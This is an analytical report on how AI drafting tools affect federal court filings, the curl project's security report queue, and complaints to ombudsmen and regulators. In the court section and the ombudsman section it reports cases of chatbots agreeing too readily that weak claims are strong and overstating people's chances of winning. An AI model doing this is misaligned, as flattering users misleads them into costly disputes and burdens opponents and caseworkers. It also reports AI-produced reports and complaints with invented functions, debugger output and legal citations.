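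One of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 was falsely flagged, a rate of 0.125%. At that rate, 200 human-written complaints would produce an average of 0.25 false flags, but the early 2026 sample had 36 flags. One error is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even the top of a 95% confidence interval, about 0.7%, would produce only one or two false flags. False positives alone could explain the 18% only if their rate had risen about 144-fold. Some rise is possible, because people may have picked up habits from chatbot prose and the new litigants may write differently from earlier ones, but an increase that large is hard to believe.

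The 18% comes from a sample that includes lawyers' complaints, so it is not the share of self-represented complaints that used AI. The sample probably overrepresents lawyers' complaints, because it comes from a public archive to which lawyers, journalists and researchers upload documents. The test shows that some federal complaints contain AI text, but it does not link that text to the additional cases.

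Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked only at self-represented plaintiffs. Across about 2.8 million federal filings from 2008 to 2025, their share rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT to 16.9% afterwards, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter. Cohen-Sasson also examined 12,842 of their complaints in two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. The study scored each complaint on how even its sentence lengths were, how often it used words typical of AI prose and how varied its vocabulary was. Some human writers score high on all three, so the useful figure is the increase from the pre-ChatGPT level. The flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely and by 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose.

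The flagged complaints looked more like legal documents, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in unflagged ones. But judges dismissed more of them, 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended and 53.6% of the unflagged. Nearly 48% of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39% of the unflagged. Plaintiffs won 3 of 47 judgments in flagged cases and 28 of 333 in unflagged cases, which is too few to show a difference.

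Cohen-Sasson suggests several possible reasons. A chatbot may add citations without the specific facts that a judge looks for at this stage. Easier drafting may lead people to file weaker cases. Or the chatbot may agree too readily with a user who believes that a poor claim is strong. The study cannot separate these explanations, and part of the gap may not be real. The flagged share grew over time, so flagged cases are newer on average, and the newer cases that have already ended are those that ended quickly. Shah and Levy's window guards against this problem, but Cohen-Sasson compares only finished cases and acknowledges that this may over-represent early endings.

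The two studies' findings on outcomes are compatible. If about a sixth of cases are flagged and judges dismiss those cases 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by little more than one point. A change that small would be hard to see in Shah and Levy's figures.

Flagged complaints also came more often from first-time filers, 79.4% against 70.2%. "First-time" means that the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample, so the person may have sued elsewhere. Still, the ageing problem works against this result, because a newer complaint has more earlier complaints in which the same name could have appeared. The difference is fairly good evidence that AI-assisted litigation is not just the work of a few people who sue constantly. Shah and Levy's preliminary check of surnames also suggests that repeat filers account for only a small part of the rise.

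### Is AI the cause?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy cannot prove that AI is driving the increase. Shah and Levy acknowledge that they "do not claim to identify a causal effect of GPT-4", because everyone gained access to each new model at the same time, leaving no group without AI for comparison. Yet their conclusion describes a "technology-driven increase", which goes further than that caveat allows. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts similarly said in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that nobody has been able to show that AI drives litigation that would otherwise have stayed out of court.

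Georgetown Law also points out that filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In Shah and Levy's case-level records, the self-represented share rose from 12.5% in 2021 to 14.1% in 2022, but it had also been 14.1% in 2019, so this looks like a return to the pre-pandemic level. By 2025 it had reached 19.9%. (These shares are higher than the official ones, probably in part because they include immigration detainees' petitions for release, which U.S. Courts' *Table C-3* groups with prisoners' petitions.) Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT's release and by three points a year afterward.

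Economic hardship is a stronger alternative explanation for the recent rise in self-representation. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more people were falling behind on loans. Hard times have raised the self-represented share before. In Gough and Taylor Poppe's figures, it rose from 9.9% in 2006 to 13.8% in 2012, which fits poorly with Shah and Levy's claim that the Great Recession did not affect the rate. The recent increase was larger, though, and took two years rather than six.

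Georgetown Law reasons that people who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer, so hardship should have increased the number of self-represented defendants, but that number fell. Hardship could still lead people to bring cases themselves, for example to fight a foreclosure. Georgetown Law also points out that separating simple cases from complex ones partly separates litigants by wealth, since people who own patents or shares can usually pay a lawyer. However, Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented cases with a waived filing fee fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The surge therefore did not come mainly from the very poorest, although some households can pay the $405 fee but not a lawyer. Hardship and AI may also both contribute, if hardship leaves people with a grievance and no lawyer and AI then lets them file.

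Federal agencies have also withdrawn from enforcement, which may leave people to sue for themselves. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation and later lost 70% of its lawyers. This withdrawal cannot explain the growth up to September 2024, which came before the change of administration, but it might explain some of the later growth. Self-represented cases increased by about 4,100 in 2024 and by about 10,000 in 2025, and Shah and Levy say that the growth in docket entries did not begin until 2025. The 158% figure comes from a quarter in which both AI use and the retreat from enforcement were well under way.

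Georgetown Law objects that the study establishing the Pangram detector's accuracy did not test it on legal text. Shah and Levy's 800 older complaints test it on legal text for false positives, but they do not show how much AI text it misses. Georgetown Law cites one study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6%, but missed AI text would mean that the true share is higher than 18%.

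### Whether to call it a burden

Georgetown Law also objects to the word "burden", which in its view blames people for using the only help they can afford. Filing statistics give the objection some support. Federal courts received about 31,170 more civil cases in 2025 than the pre-AI average, and 41% of the additional cases had lawyers. Cases with lawyers also averaged 22.5 entries in their first 180 days, up from 18.2. There were roughly 193,000 such cases a year before AI, far more than self-represented cases, so that increase alone would add about 830,000 entries a year. Increases in the number of self-represented cases and in the entries per case would add about 575,000. This rough calculation applies one quarter's averages to a whole year, but it suggests that lawyers have added at least as much to the courts' paperwork as people without them.

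Shah and Levy did not find that anyone was waiting longer. Cases were ending about as fast as before, with or without lawyers. They have shown that courts handle more documents, but their warning about longer queues is still a forecast. If it comes true, the people waiting will include other self-represented litigants.

These statistics do not include the other side's costs. James Tyminski, a lawyer who represents defendants, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he believes she drafted with AI. The court struck most of them and then dismissed her case. His client had to pay for the defence, and Tyminski thinks the plaintiff would have recovered something if she had hired a lawyer.

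Some people have used AI to get a hearing they could not have got otherwise. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, asked about 80 lawyers and legal organisations to take cases against four universities that had rejected his son, and none agreed. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI and have partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes a father without a lawyer who used ChatGPT in a custody dispute and obtained a favourable order from a Supreme Court justice. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard has value even to people who lose. That is a reason to count some dismissed cases as a benefit to the sender, though it does not reduce what the defendant spent.

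### What would separate the explanations

State courts would be a good place to test whether hardship or AI is the main cause, because they handle over 90% of US cases and see far more ordinary debt disputes. If hardship is the main cause, self-represented cases should have grown most where missed payments rose most, and among defendants as well as plaintiffs. If AI is the main cause, the growth should follow AI use even where the local economy is healthy, and most of it should come from plaintiffs. Shah and Levy have begun to collect state data and expect a larger effect in state courts, because fees are lower and the rules simpler.

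Staggered access would give a clearer answer. A legal aid organisation with a waiting list could draw lots to decide who gets an AI drafting tool now and who gets it in six months. Both groups would face the same economy and government, so a difference in how many people sued would be due to the tool. Some people in the second group would use a free chatbot anyway, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. If the researchers also recorded the hours that opponents and court staff spent on each case, they could compare the senders' gains with the burden on everyone else.

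Easier checks are possible in the meantime. Researchers could run a detector only on complaints filed without a lawyer and see whether the case types with the most AI text also grew fastest. Lawyers could rate the strength of the claims without knowing which complaints were flagged, to test whether easier drafting brings in weaker cases. Court clerks could ask people who file without a lawyer whether they used AI and whether they would have sued without it. People are poor judges of what they would have done, but filing records don't contain this information.

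## One software project's record of AI-written security reports

Court records can be used to count documents, but they seldom show whether the documents' claims were true, because most cases end before anyone decides. A software security team has to decide whether each report it receives is true. The team behind curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, publishes many of its decisions, and curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about them since before AI-drafted reports began to arrive. Many of the reports the team received during 2025 were invented. By the spring of 2026 most were accurate, and the team had more work than ever.

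### How curl handles a report

Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) estimates that there are perhaps 30 billion copies of curl in the world, in phones, cars, televisions and printers. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes how seven experienced maintainers handled the three or four security reports that arrived each week in the autumn of 2025. Reporters used HackerOne, a website where people can privately report flaws to a software project. Someone on the team usually replied within an hour. Several members then read the relevant code, ran any test the reporter had supplied and asked follow-up questions. This review took between a few hours and several days, and most reports did not proceed beyond it.

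When the team confirms a vulnerability, it agrees on a severity (low, medium, high or critical), writes a fix and works out which versions of curl have the flaw. It also publishes a detailed advisory and assigns a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue that software companies around the world follow.

Handling security reports takes priority over other work. In early 2024, Stenberg pointed out that a false report can stop a developer from fixing a bug that really annoys people, and that a well-written one does so for longer. In his example, from December 2023, a user reported that part of curl could write past the end of the memory reserved for it. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. Nineteen minutes after acknowledging it, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the problem. He asked the reporter where it was, received a series of invented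 answers and closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that AI had written the replies but could not be sure.

Producing such reports costs far less than checking them. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quote a calculation by the company Contrast Security about an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them all would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much, assuming half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, which is short by curl's standards.

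### An invented report

In May 2025 someone reported a "novel exploit" in the way curl handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a February 2026 talk at FOSDEM, an open source conference, where Stenberg showed the report. The reporter had included a demonstration of the attack, a description of the test environment and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. Maintainers normally have to ask for this kind of material.

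In his slides for the talk, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), Stenberg wrote, "Nothing in this report is real". The function that supposedly contained the flaw does not exist in curl, the crash does not happen, and the debugger session was fake, including the values listed for the processor's registers.

Searching for the function's name would have quickly shown that the report was fake. But the report included debugger output, which used to be good evidence that somebody had run the program and watched it fail. Stenberg told the audience that he was inexperienced with such reports at the time and wasted far too long on this one.

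He estimated that 30% to 70% of submissions were AI "slop" but said the exact rate was hard to assess. He identified slop by its style, such as excessive politeness, flawless English and long bulleted lists, so this estimate is much weaker than the confirmed rate, which is the share of reports that the team accepts as real vulnerabilities after checking them. People also sent bad reports without using AI. For example, some reported finding curl's code repository, which is public.

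Most of these senders believed what they reported. Stenberg said many people sincerely believe a chatbot will find a security problem if they ask it for one, and then feel they ought to report it. The senders also had a financial reason to report, because curl paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one.

### More accurate reports, more work

By early 2024 curl had received 415 reports under its reward programme. The team confirmed 64 as vulnerabilities, or 15%, and another 77 mostly pointed to ordinary bugs. The other 274 identified neither. Stenberg noticed a decline in the second half of 2024, and in 2025 the confirmed rate fell below 5%. On 31 January 2026 curl ended the rewards, after paying out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019.

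The reports changed in March. The confirmed rate was back at 15% to 16%, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In late May he said the volume was four to five times that of 2024, or more than one report a day.

The table below sets the 2024 volume at 1. For spring 2026 it uses 4.5, the middle of Stenberg's range, and for 2025 it uses half of that. Unconfirmed reports equal the volume multiplied by one minus the confirmed rate.

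| Period | Reports (2024 = 1) | Confirmed rate | Confirmed reports | Unconfirmed reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 15% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 2025 | 2.25 | 5% | 0.11 | 2.14 |
| Spring 2026 | 4.5 | 15.5% | 0.70 | 3.80 |

Between 2025 and spring 2026, the share of reports confirmed as real vulnerabilities roughly tripled, but the volume of reports doubled, so the number of unconfirmed reports still rose by about three-quarters. That number would have fallen only if more than half of all reports had been real vulnerabilities. The number of confirmed reports rose at least sixfold, and each of those also needs a fix and an advisory.

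Many of the unconfirmed reports were still useful. Stenberg later wrote that about 43% of the vulnerability reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs. On the table's scale, that is 1.9 of the 3.8 unconfirmed reports in spring 2026, which leaves 1.9 that described no real problem. He gives no such figure for 2025. If the share that year was 19%, as it had been up to early 2024, about 1.7 reports described no real problem. On that assumption, the number of such reports hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, and nearly all the growth came from reports of real bugs or vulnerabilities.

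These are counts of reports, because curl does not publish the hours it spends on them. The hours probably grew faster than the counts, since Stenberg says in his slides that higher-quality reports take more time. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a nonexistent function after finding that the function doesn't exist, but when a report correctly describes odd behaviour, the team has to work out whether an attacker could use it.

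### October to December 2026

On 14 October curl released a version that fixed 24 vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026, the maintainers also had to add the fixes to three older versions they still support, which took 55 patches. They had brought the release forward because of one report, about a flaw that Anthropic had found and they had rated high severity. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that curl had published only two others of that severity since 2021. The flaw made curl keep using memory it had already freed, and with enough bad luck this could have let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) calls the report "awesome" and urges people to read it.

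The following weekend, Stenberg started catching up on the backlog. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026, about ten new reports arrived each day over that weekend and the days after it. A full week at that pace would have brought about 70 reports, twenty times as many as in a typical week a year earlier, though this was a burst, not the month's average.

In response, the team has since 26 October required anyone reporting a flaw of low or medium severity to post it publicly on GitHub, the site that hosts curl's code. Only reports of serious flaws stay private. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that outsiders can now help to assess a report and check the fix. Attackers can read the reports too, and he accepts that this gives them a little more time to exploit a flaw before users have the new version.

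The same 24 October newsletter announced a limit on pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. People had been sending more changes made with AI, often with long generated explanations that Stenberg suspected some contributors did not understand. Each contributor may now have at most two pull requests open at once, whether or not they use AI.

Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 5 December that the team had 19 more vulnerabilities ready to announce with a release due four days later. Curl had already published 45 that year by mid-September, according to his newsletter of 18 September 2026. With the 24 from October, the total for the year would reach 88. Curl had confirmed about 80 in the five or so years before September 2025.

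### A batch that curl had asked for

After Anthropic found the serious flaw, curl joined the company's OSS-Scanner, a service that uses AI to search important open source software for vulnerabilities. Curl therefore agreed to receive these reports, unlike most recipients of AI-written messages. On 5 November it received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, along with 23 other findings that the email described as ordinary bugs. Stenberg posted the 45 reports on GitHub over several days so that they would not all land on the team at once. The maintainers reached an initial verdict on each, and Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the results:

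| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 cases the scanner reported as vulnerabilities, 41 (91%) involved something that needed fixing, and the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities. The team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have confirmed a few more a year earlier. In the one case that was completely wrong, the scanner's proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it reported.

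Many of the bugs were theoretical problems that no user had ever run into. Some of the proposed patches were nearly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unresolved on 18 November. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Another 25, all low severity, arrived in the first week of December, and the team put them off until after its release.

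### Safer users and exhausted maintainers

Even the trivial reports improve curl slightly, and a few protect a great many people. The flaws were in the code before anyone reported them, and attackers can run the same AI tools. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg rejects the advice to disregard anything made with AI, because users would stay exposed to flaws that the team knew about. He says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and that all of the hundreds of reports in recent months involved AI in some way. He can usually recognize AI involvement from a report's length and wording.

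AI has also helped the senders. A reporter who struggles with English can now explain a flaw clearly, and Stenberg has never objected to this use of AI. Building a test that triggers the flaw used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's work, and he says it now takes "a prompt or two". These tests also help maintainers, who can run one instead of reconstructing the problem from a description.

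The work behind these benefits takes up the maintainers' time and strains their health. Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week on curl before the surge. In May he wrote that he was working more than ever, that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and that he was worried about his teammates. By October he described all the key maintainers as overloaded. Some companies pay for support, which makes him one of the few people who can work on curl full time, but most companies that use curl pay nothing.

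In terms of the simple cost model, the extra reports are also worth less on average than the earlier ones, but still take a lot of effort to read. Many describe odd combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Stenberg wrote that taking these through the whole CVE procedure protects no users and creates work for everyone who has to react to the announcement.

Part of the maintainers' workload comes from how senders label their findings. In September the security company Aisle sent curl 160 findings and said they were not vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed that most were real bugs and fixed whichever ones they liked, with no deadline, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 25 September 2026. The 36 ordinary bugs from OSS-Scanner were reported as vulnerabilities, and the team worked hard for days to assess them. An AI tool better at judging whether a bug endangers anyone would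 spare curl much of this urgent work, even if it found as many bugs.

Real vulnerabilities would still take work to fix. Aisle's engineers, using AI tools and their own judgement, found 35 vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, more than any other group or person has. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) is entirely positive about the company. Reports are much less of a burden when the sender helps with the repairs, and Aisle's staff have also written dozens of changes to curl's code.

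### How typical curl is

In 2025 curl was unusual among open source projects that paid rewards for security reports. HackerOne compared it with others, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that curl's report volume had risen sharply over four quarters while theirs had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the explanation, but rewards alone cannot explain the difference, because the other projects paid them too. A member of the FOSDEM audience also said that such reports had risen by 600% at a project with no rewards, so a surge can happen without them. Curl's fame may have played a part.

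The surge of accurate reports in 2026 also reached many other projects. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether others had noticed it, people from at least 27 other projects said they had, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Ruby. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed nothing had less reason to answer. The poll shows that the trend extends well beyond curl, but it can't establish what share of projects are affected.

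Curl probably receives more reports than most projects, but it also has more people to deal with them. According to Stenberg's slides, most open source projects have a single maintainer, often working in their spare time. One report that takes two days might use up all the time that person has that month. Curl's confirmed rate may not apply to other software. People have examined its code unusually thoroughly for decades, and the same tools might find more serious flaws in a project that has had less attention.

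### Remedies

Curl added a question to its submission form about whether reporters had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four had answered honestly. Bans did little because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule discouraged some people, but not enough.

Ending the rewards probably helped reduce invented reports, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes made at the same time. Four days after the programme closed, Stenberg posted that the closure might not make much difference. Reports then dropped substantially, but curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and some senders may not have found the new address. GitHub's private reporting system lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. The number of reports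 soon passed its 2025 level, but the invented ones became rare. The end of the rewards may have driven off people hoping for quick money, or AI tools may have become good enough that even careless users sent real findings. The second explanation seems more likely because other projects saw the same rise in quality.

Curl decided not to charge people to submit a report, although a fee of this kind worked well for the imaginary housing office. Stenberg expected international payments and refunds to create extra work, and he feared that a fee would put off some people with genuine findings.

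In July 2026 the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports except from customers with support contracts. Stenberg writes in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Only one person tried to get around the pause, by writing to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored the email. Within days the maintainers felt relieved. They reviewed waiting contributions and returned to neglected parts of the code, work the reports had apparently been displacing. But a pause postpones reports without reducing their number, and anyone who found a dangerous flaw in early July had to wait a month to report it. When the pause ended, Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited.

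The October measures are too recent to judge fully. The limit on pull requests, which does not apply to security reports, stops one person from taking up too much of the reviewers' time, and it has not kept newcomers away. By December, more people had contributed code in 2026 than in any earlier year, many of them for the first time. Stenberg thinks AI gave them the help and confidence to do it. He is pleased, though he now spends more time reviewing their work.

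Handling minor reports in public lets more people share the work, but Stenberg acknowledges that it does not reduce the work each report requires. The team cannot dismiss every low-severity flaw, because a reporter could appeal and another organisation would issue the CVE number. It can refuse far-fetched ones, and has begun to do so more often. curl's disclosure policy also asks reporters to explain the problem briefly "in your own human voice" and not to paste long AI-generated explanations. That request may last longer than the question about AI use did, because a maintainer can quickly see whether someone has followed it.

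## What ombudsmen, regulators and councils report about AI-written complaints

Public complaint bodies can rarely stop taking complaints when they fall behind, as curl's maintainers did when they stopped accepting most vulnerability reports for a month. Regulators and ombudsmen, who look into people's complaints about institutions, usually have to consider every complaint they receive, and most charge the complainant nothing. In British schools, leaders must investigate when they receive a formal complaint letter, according to Schools Week's *Huge rise in parent complaints driven by AI, headteachers warn*. Etherington (2026) points out in *The “Inequality of Arms” Problem* that AI has not changed regulators' duties to investigate fairly and give reasons for their decisions.

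The organisation complained about may also have to pay. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service is free to consumers, but a bank pays £650 for each complaint after its first three in a financial year, according to City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul*.

### More complaints

Many of these bodies report steep rises. The table's figures for the European Ombudsman come from its own announcement, and those for Australia's workplace tribunal come from the Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026). The rest come from Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*, Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*, Legal Futures' *Reports to BSB about barrister conduct jump by 24%* and Legal IT Insider's *Bar Standards Board sees influx of AI-generated complaints against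 barristers*.

| Body | Latest count | Change | Cause the body gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Ombudsman | 3,490 complaints in 2025 | Up 54% in a year | Partly AI tools that suggest the office |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | 2,725 complaints in 2025 | Almost five times the 2024 figure | Automated and AI-based tools |
| Fair Work Commission, Australia | 44,039 applications, July 2025 to April 2026 | Workload up an estimated 70% in three years | AI, among several causes |
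| Australian Financial Complaints Authority | Over 30,000 complaints, January to March 2026 | Up 23% in a year | None for the rise itself |
| Bar Standards Board, England and Wales | 1,143 reports, April to September | Up 24% | At first no single cause, later partly AI |

The Fair Work Commission makes the boldest claim. Its *President’s statement and draft guidance for use of generative AI published* (2026) refers to an "unprecedented GenAI-driven increase in our workload". Two months later its general manager, Murray Furlong, gave a longer list of pressures, including more applicants without a lawyer, tight budgets, several very large cases and about 1,400 extra rulings resulting from a court decision.

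Until 2023, the Fair Work Commission normally received just above 30,000 applications a year, according to Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission*. In the ten months to April 2026, applications arrived at a rate of nearly 53,000 a year. HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* reports that the commission's president traced the growth to traditional types of case such as unfair dismissal, so the new powers the government gave the commission after 2022 probably don't explain it. That makes AI a more plausible cause. Early results from research for the commission suggest that a significant proportion of applicants use AI, but some of them would have applied anyway.

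A spokesperson for the Australian Financial Complaints Authority told Capital Brief that AI use was increasing and that irrelevant or inaccurate material could slow cases down. The spokesperson was more cautious than the headlines about the authority, and did not attribute the 23% rise to AI in either remark.

The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, has changed its explanation for a rise in reports. Its director general, Mark Neale, first said that it had found no single cause and that the rise might reflect "general disenchantment". In a later business plan, his interim successor, Steven Haines, called AI "now a contributing factor". The board has missed its targets for how quickly it reviews reports. Reports of possible misconduct to the Solicitors Regulation Authority also rose, to 8,955 in six months, 58% more than in the same period two years earlier, according to its *New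 data reveals significant rise in reports and investigations* (2026). When complaints to the Legal Ombudsman also reached a record, none of the three bodies could say why, according to Legal Futures' *Legal Ombudsman receives record number of complaints*.

### Chatbots that recommend the ombudsman

AI can increase the number of complaints by telling people where to complain, even when it drafts none of them. The European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, believes that part of its 54% rise in complaints came from people who learned about the office when they asked an AI tool for help. The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* reports that complainants also used AI to word their complaints.

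European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho gives a broader explanation in her office's *Annual Report 2025*. She writes that the increase may reflect greater awareness of the office and of people's rights, easier access to official procedures, and higher expectations of a prompt reply.

A referral helps someone with a real grievance against an EU institution but wastes the time of someone whose dispute is with a landlord. The office received 1,226 more complaints in 2025 than in 2024 but opened only 77 more inquiries. This may be because many of the new complaints fell outside its powers, and the office has taken steps to reduce such complaints, but inquiries may also have lagged because staff were busy. At the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, most of the new complaints were inadmissible, and many concerned private companies or national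 authorities.

Better referrals would avoid much of this work. The European Ombudsman's website has an interactive guide that gave advice 20,182 times in 2025, according to the office's *Advice and complaints in 2025*. A chatbot could ask the same kind of questions before recommending the Ombudsman.

Chatbots can also cause disputes. Belgium's Pensions Ombudsman described people who ask an AI tool about their pension and then doubt the pension service when its answer differs, according to European Pensions' *‘New development’ as AI use features in Belgian pension complaints*.

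### Longer complaints and invented rules

Karen Stevens, New Zealand's insurance and financial services ombudsman, has seen complaints of 300 pages, according to *AI-written complaints too long and often wrong, ombudsman says*. Her case managers have to search the text to find out what went wrong. British public bodies told the BBC that complaints which once fitted on one sheet could now run to 20 pages, and one complaint about bin collection took 27. CCMA's *AI is Having a Major Impact on Complaint Handling*, which relays these findings, also quotes Deborah Evans, the head of Lawyers in Local Government, who estimated that her organisation needed twice its workforce to cope.

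Staff remember extreme cases like these, so an average page count from before and after 2022 would be more informative.

Some of the worst cases come from professionals. Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) describes claims firms and lawyers who answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages containing multiple errors. These representatives can take up to 30% of any award, so their clients may be paying for text that delays their own cases. Other consumers wait longer too.

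Legal errors add to the work of checking a complaint, even a short one. The Financial Ombudsman Service has received complaints that cite laws, regulations and past ombudsman decisions that do not exist. In Australia, financial complaints have included legal arguments that do not apply under Australian law. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees freedom of information, has found that AI-generated requests frequently "misinterpret or misquote" the legislation, according to CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*.

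Much of this legal material is unnecessary because the Financial Ombudsman Service decides what is fair and reasonable, and it would rather hear what happened in the consumer's own words. Etherington adds that a regulator must consider a submission but need not answer every point in it. A caseworker can ignore an irrelevant citation, but must first work out that it is irrelevant.

AI can also prolong a dispute by making people too confident. In New Zealand, a Google AI summary suggested that up to 90% of insurance complaints could succeed "if people persist", which Stevens called misleading. She thinks complaints may have risen because AI makes complaining easier, or because it tells people they will win. A New Zealand tribunal awarded $80 to a tenant who had used AI to claim $40,000 over problems that included unsafe drinking water and a broken dryer, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s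 workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*.

The Financial Ombudsman Service has seen heavy AI use harden people's positions in some types of case, so more of them reject the first assessment and ask an ombudsman for a final decision. In a small sample, it estimated that AI had contributed to up to 35% of replies to first assessments, and made some of them clearer. A school leader, Dr Foley, told Tes that parents seem to put a school's carefully written reply into a chatbot within 24 hours and ask how to take the complaint further. Some go straight to the schools inspectorate or the teaching regulator. The school then has to answer letters from the Department for Education and other bodies about the same complaint.

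### Testing AI as the explanation

The Financial Ombudsman Service received 47,300 complaints between October and December 2025, down from 68,400 in the same months of 2024. Yet in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, its chief operating officer, Harris (2026), describes a clear rise in AI use by consumers over the past year. This suggests that easier writing is not the main force behind complaint numbers. If it were, they should have risen almost everywhere as more people used AI.

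City AM gives two reasons for the fall. Since April 2025, professional representatives have had to pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a financial year. The financial regulator had also paused complaints about car loans, which fell from 14,400 a quarter to 400. That pause accounts for about two-thirds of the decline. Other complaints fell by 13%, from 54,000 to 46,900, and the fee may explain much of this. AI may still have increased complaints, but by less than the fee and other changes reduced them.

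In the United States, complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which forwards them to companies for a reply, rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) attributes the growth almost entirely to disputes about credit reports, the records that lenders use to judge borrowers. These disputes made up 88% of complaints in 2025, and their monthly number was 182% above the average for the previous two years, compared with a 38% rise for general-purpose credit cards. A chatbot can write to a bank as easily as to a credit bureau, so easier drafting alone should have produced more even growth.

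Credit repair firms promise customers better credit scores, and they dispute entries in credit reports on customers' behalf, sometimes including accurate ones. Online advisers encourage people to do the same, and a single session on the CFPB's website can produce complaints about up to four companies. Total complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In a report to Congress quoted in WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026), the CFPB says that credit repair scammers have exploited its portal "since its inception". People can also copy complaints from templates without AI. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* found that template complaints were heavily concentrated in parts of Texas, Florida and Georgia.

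AI may have expanded this business. The CFPB says that language models and AI agents help "bad actors" flood its system with duplicate and spurious complaints, but it does not say how many came from them. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 on suspicion of fraud, roughly 8% of those they received. More than 90% of these returns came from one credit bureau, so the number may reflect that company's policy as much as the amount of fraud. WTOP also mentions more innocent explanations, such as growing awareness of the CFPB and households too short of money to ignore a wrongful charge.

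School complaints also have several causes. Tes reported a National Governance Association survey in which 82% of governors and trustees said complaints had increased at their schools over the past three to five years. That period probably began before many parents used chatbots. Legal experts told Schools Week that the complaints point to damaged relationships and poor communication, which would remain even if no parent used AI.

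The evidence that AI makes complaints longer and adds false legal claims is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them more numerous. A caseworker can see an invented regulation in a letter, but cannot tell from the letter whether its sender would have complained without AI.

### What complainants gain

The same bodies also describe benefits. Harris writes that AI helps people organise their thoughts and overcome language or literacy barriers, and can make a significant difference to some vulnerable consumers and people with neurodevelopmental conditions. Clear submissions also help the ombudsman's staff reach a decision sooner. Some headteachers told Schools Week that AI had been "enabling for parents" who would otherwise have lacked the confidence to speak up.

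The best measurement of this benefit comes from *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026), which analysed 1,134,512 complaints to the CFPB from March 2015 to March 2024. The study used a commercial AI-text detector and counted a complaint as likely AI-written only if it scored at least 99%. By the last month, 9.8% of complaints met that threshold. After ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief, such as money or a corrected record, in 49.3% of the likely AI-written cases and 39.9% of the likely human-written ones.

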